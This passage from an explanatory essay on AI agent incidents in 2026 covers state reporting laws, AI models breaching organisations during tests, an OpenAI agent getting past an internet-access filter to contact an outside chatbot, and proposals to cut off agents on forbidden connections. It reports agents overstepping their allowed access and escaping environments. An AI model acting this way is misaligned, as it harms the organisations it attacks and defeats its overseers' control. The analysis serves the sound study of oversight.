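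The state laws are enforceable but narrower. As passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It defines those incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. The act does not require independent audits. New York's law requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

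### Further incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth case in September. The same kind of failure had therefore happened at Anthropic before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but no system existed to warn OpenAI in time.

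On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had restarted its largest planned training run about three weeks earlier. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the agent's run and then announced the wider pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

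The September escape did far less damage than the July attack, and OpenAI tied it to its own agent much sooner, which is some evidence that the company had improved its monitoring. It had not fixed the underlying problem, which is that agents keep finding ways out of environments that people believe to be closed. Two escapes by different routes are also what reliability theory would predict when each new model brings its own failure modes.

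### How the conditions compare with those in markets

After the flash crash, the SEC had the power to make every exchange adopt a trading pause within weeks. No US agency has comparable power over AI developers. A Senate inquiry into the break-in and a broader investigation by the Federal Trade Commission could lead to demands on companies. But the commission enforces consumer-protection and competition law, and neither it nor the Senate licenses or supervises AI models. Axios reported that the commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in did not prompt it.

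Political opposition to binding rules came from Trump, although Coffee's theory suggests that the industry would resist them. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Trump signed the voluntary accord later that month and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A company may ask for rules that suit it or burden its rivals, and its support might not survive a detailed proposal, as happened with the CFTC's rule on trading code.

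There is also no shared record of events involving AI agents. Regulators took 14 years after the flash crash to complete one for US shares and options, even though exchanges and brokers already had records to combine. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held most of the evidence about its own agents, and outside investigators depended on its cooperation. State incident reports could become a partial record, but they would cover only incidents that meet the legal definitions, and New York's will start in 2027.

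While an agent is in training or testing, developers choose which outside addresses it may contact. Any other connection is a signal almost as clear as a share's price, and a system could cut off the agent without judging whether its purpose was harmful. The September incident shows that a filter on connections can fail, so it needs a backup that doesn't share its faults. Once an agent is working for customers, it has to contact the outside world to do its job, and a forbidden connection is much harder to define.
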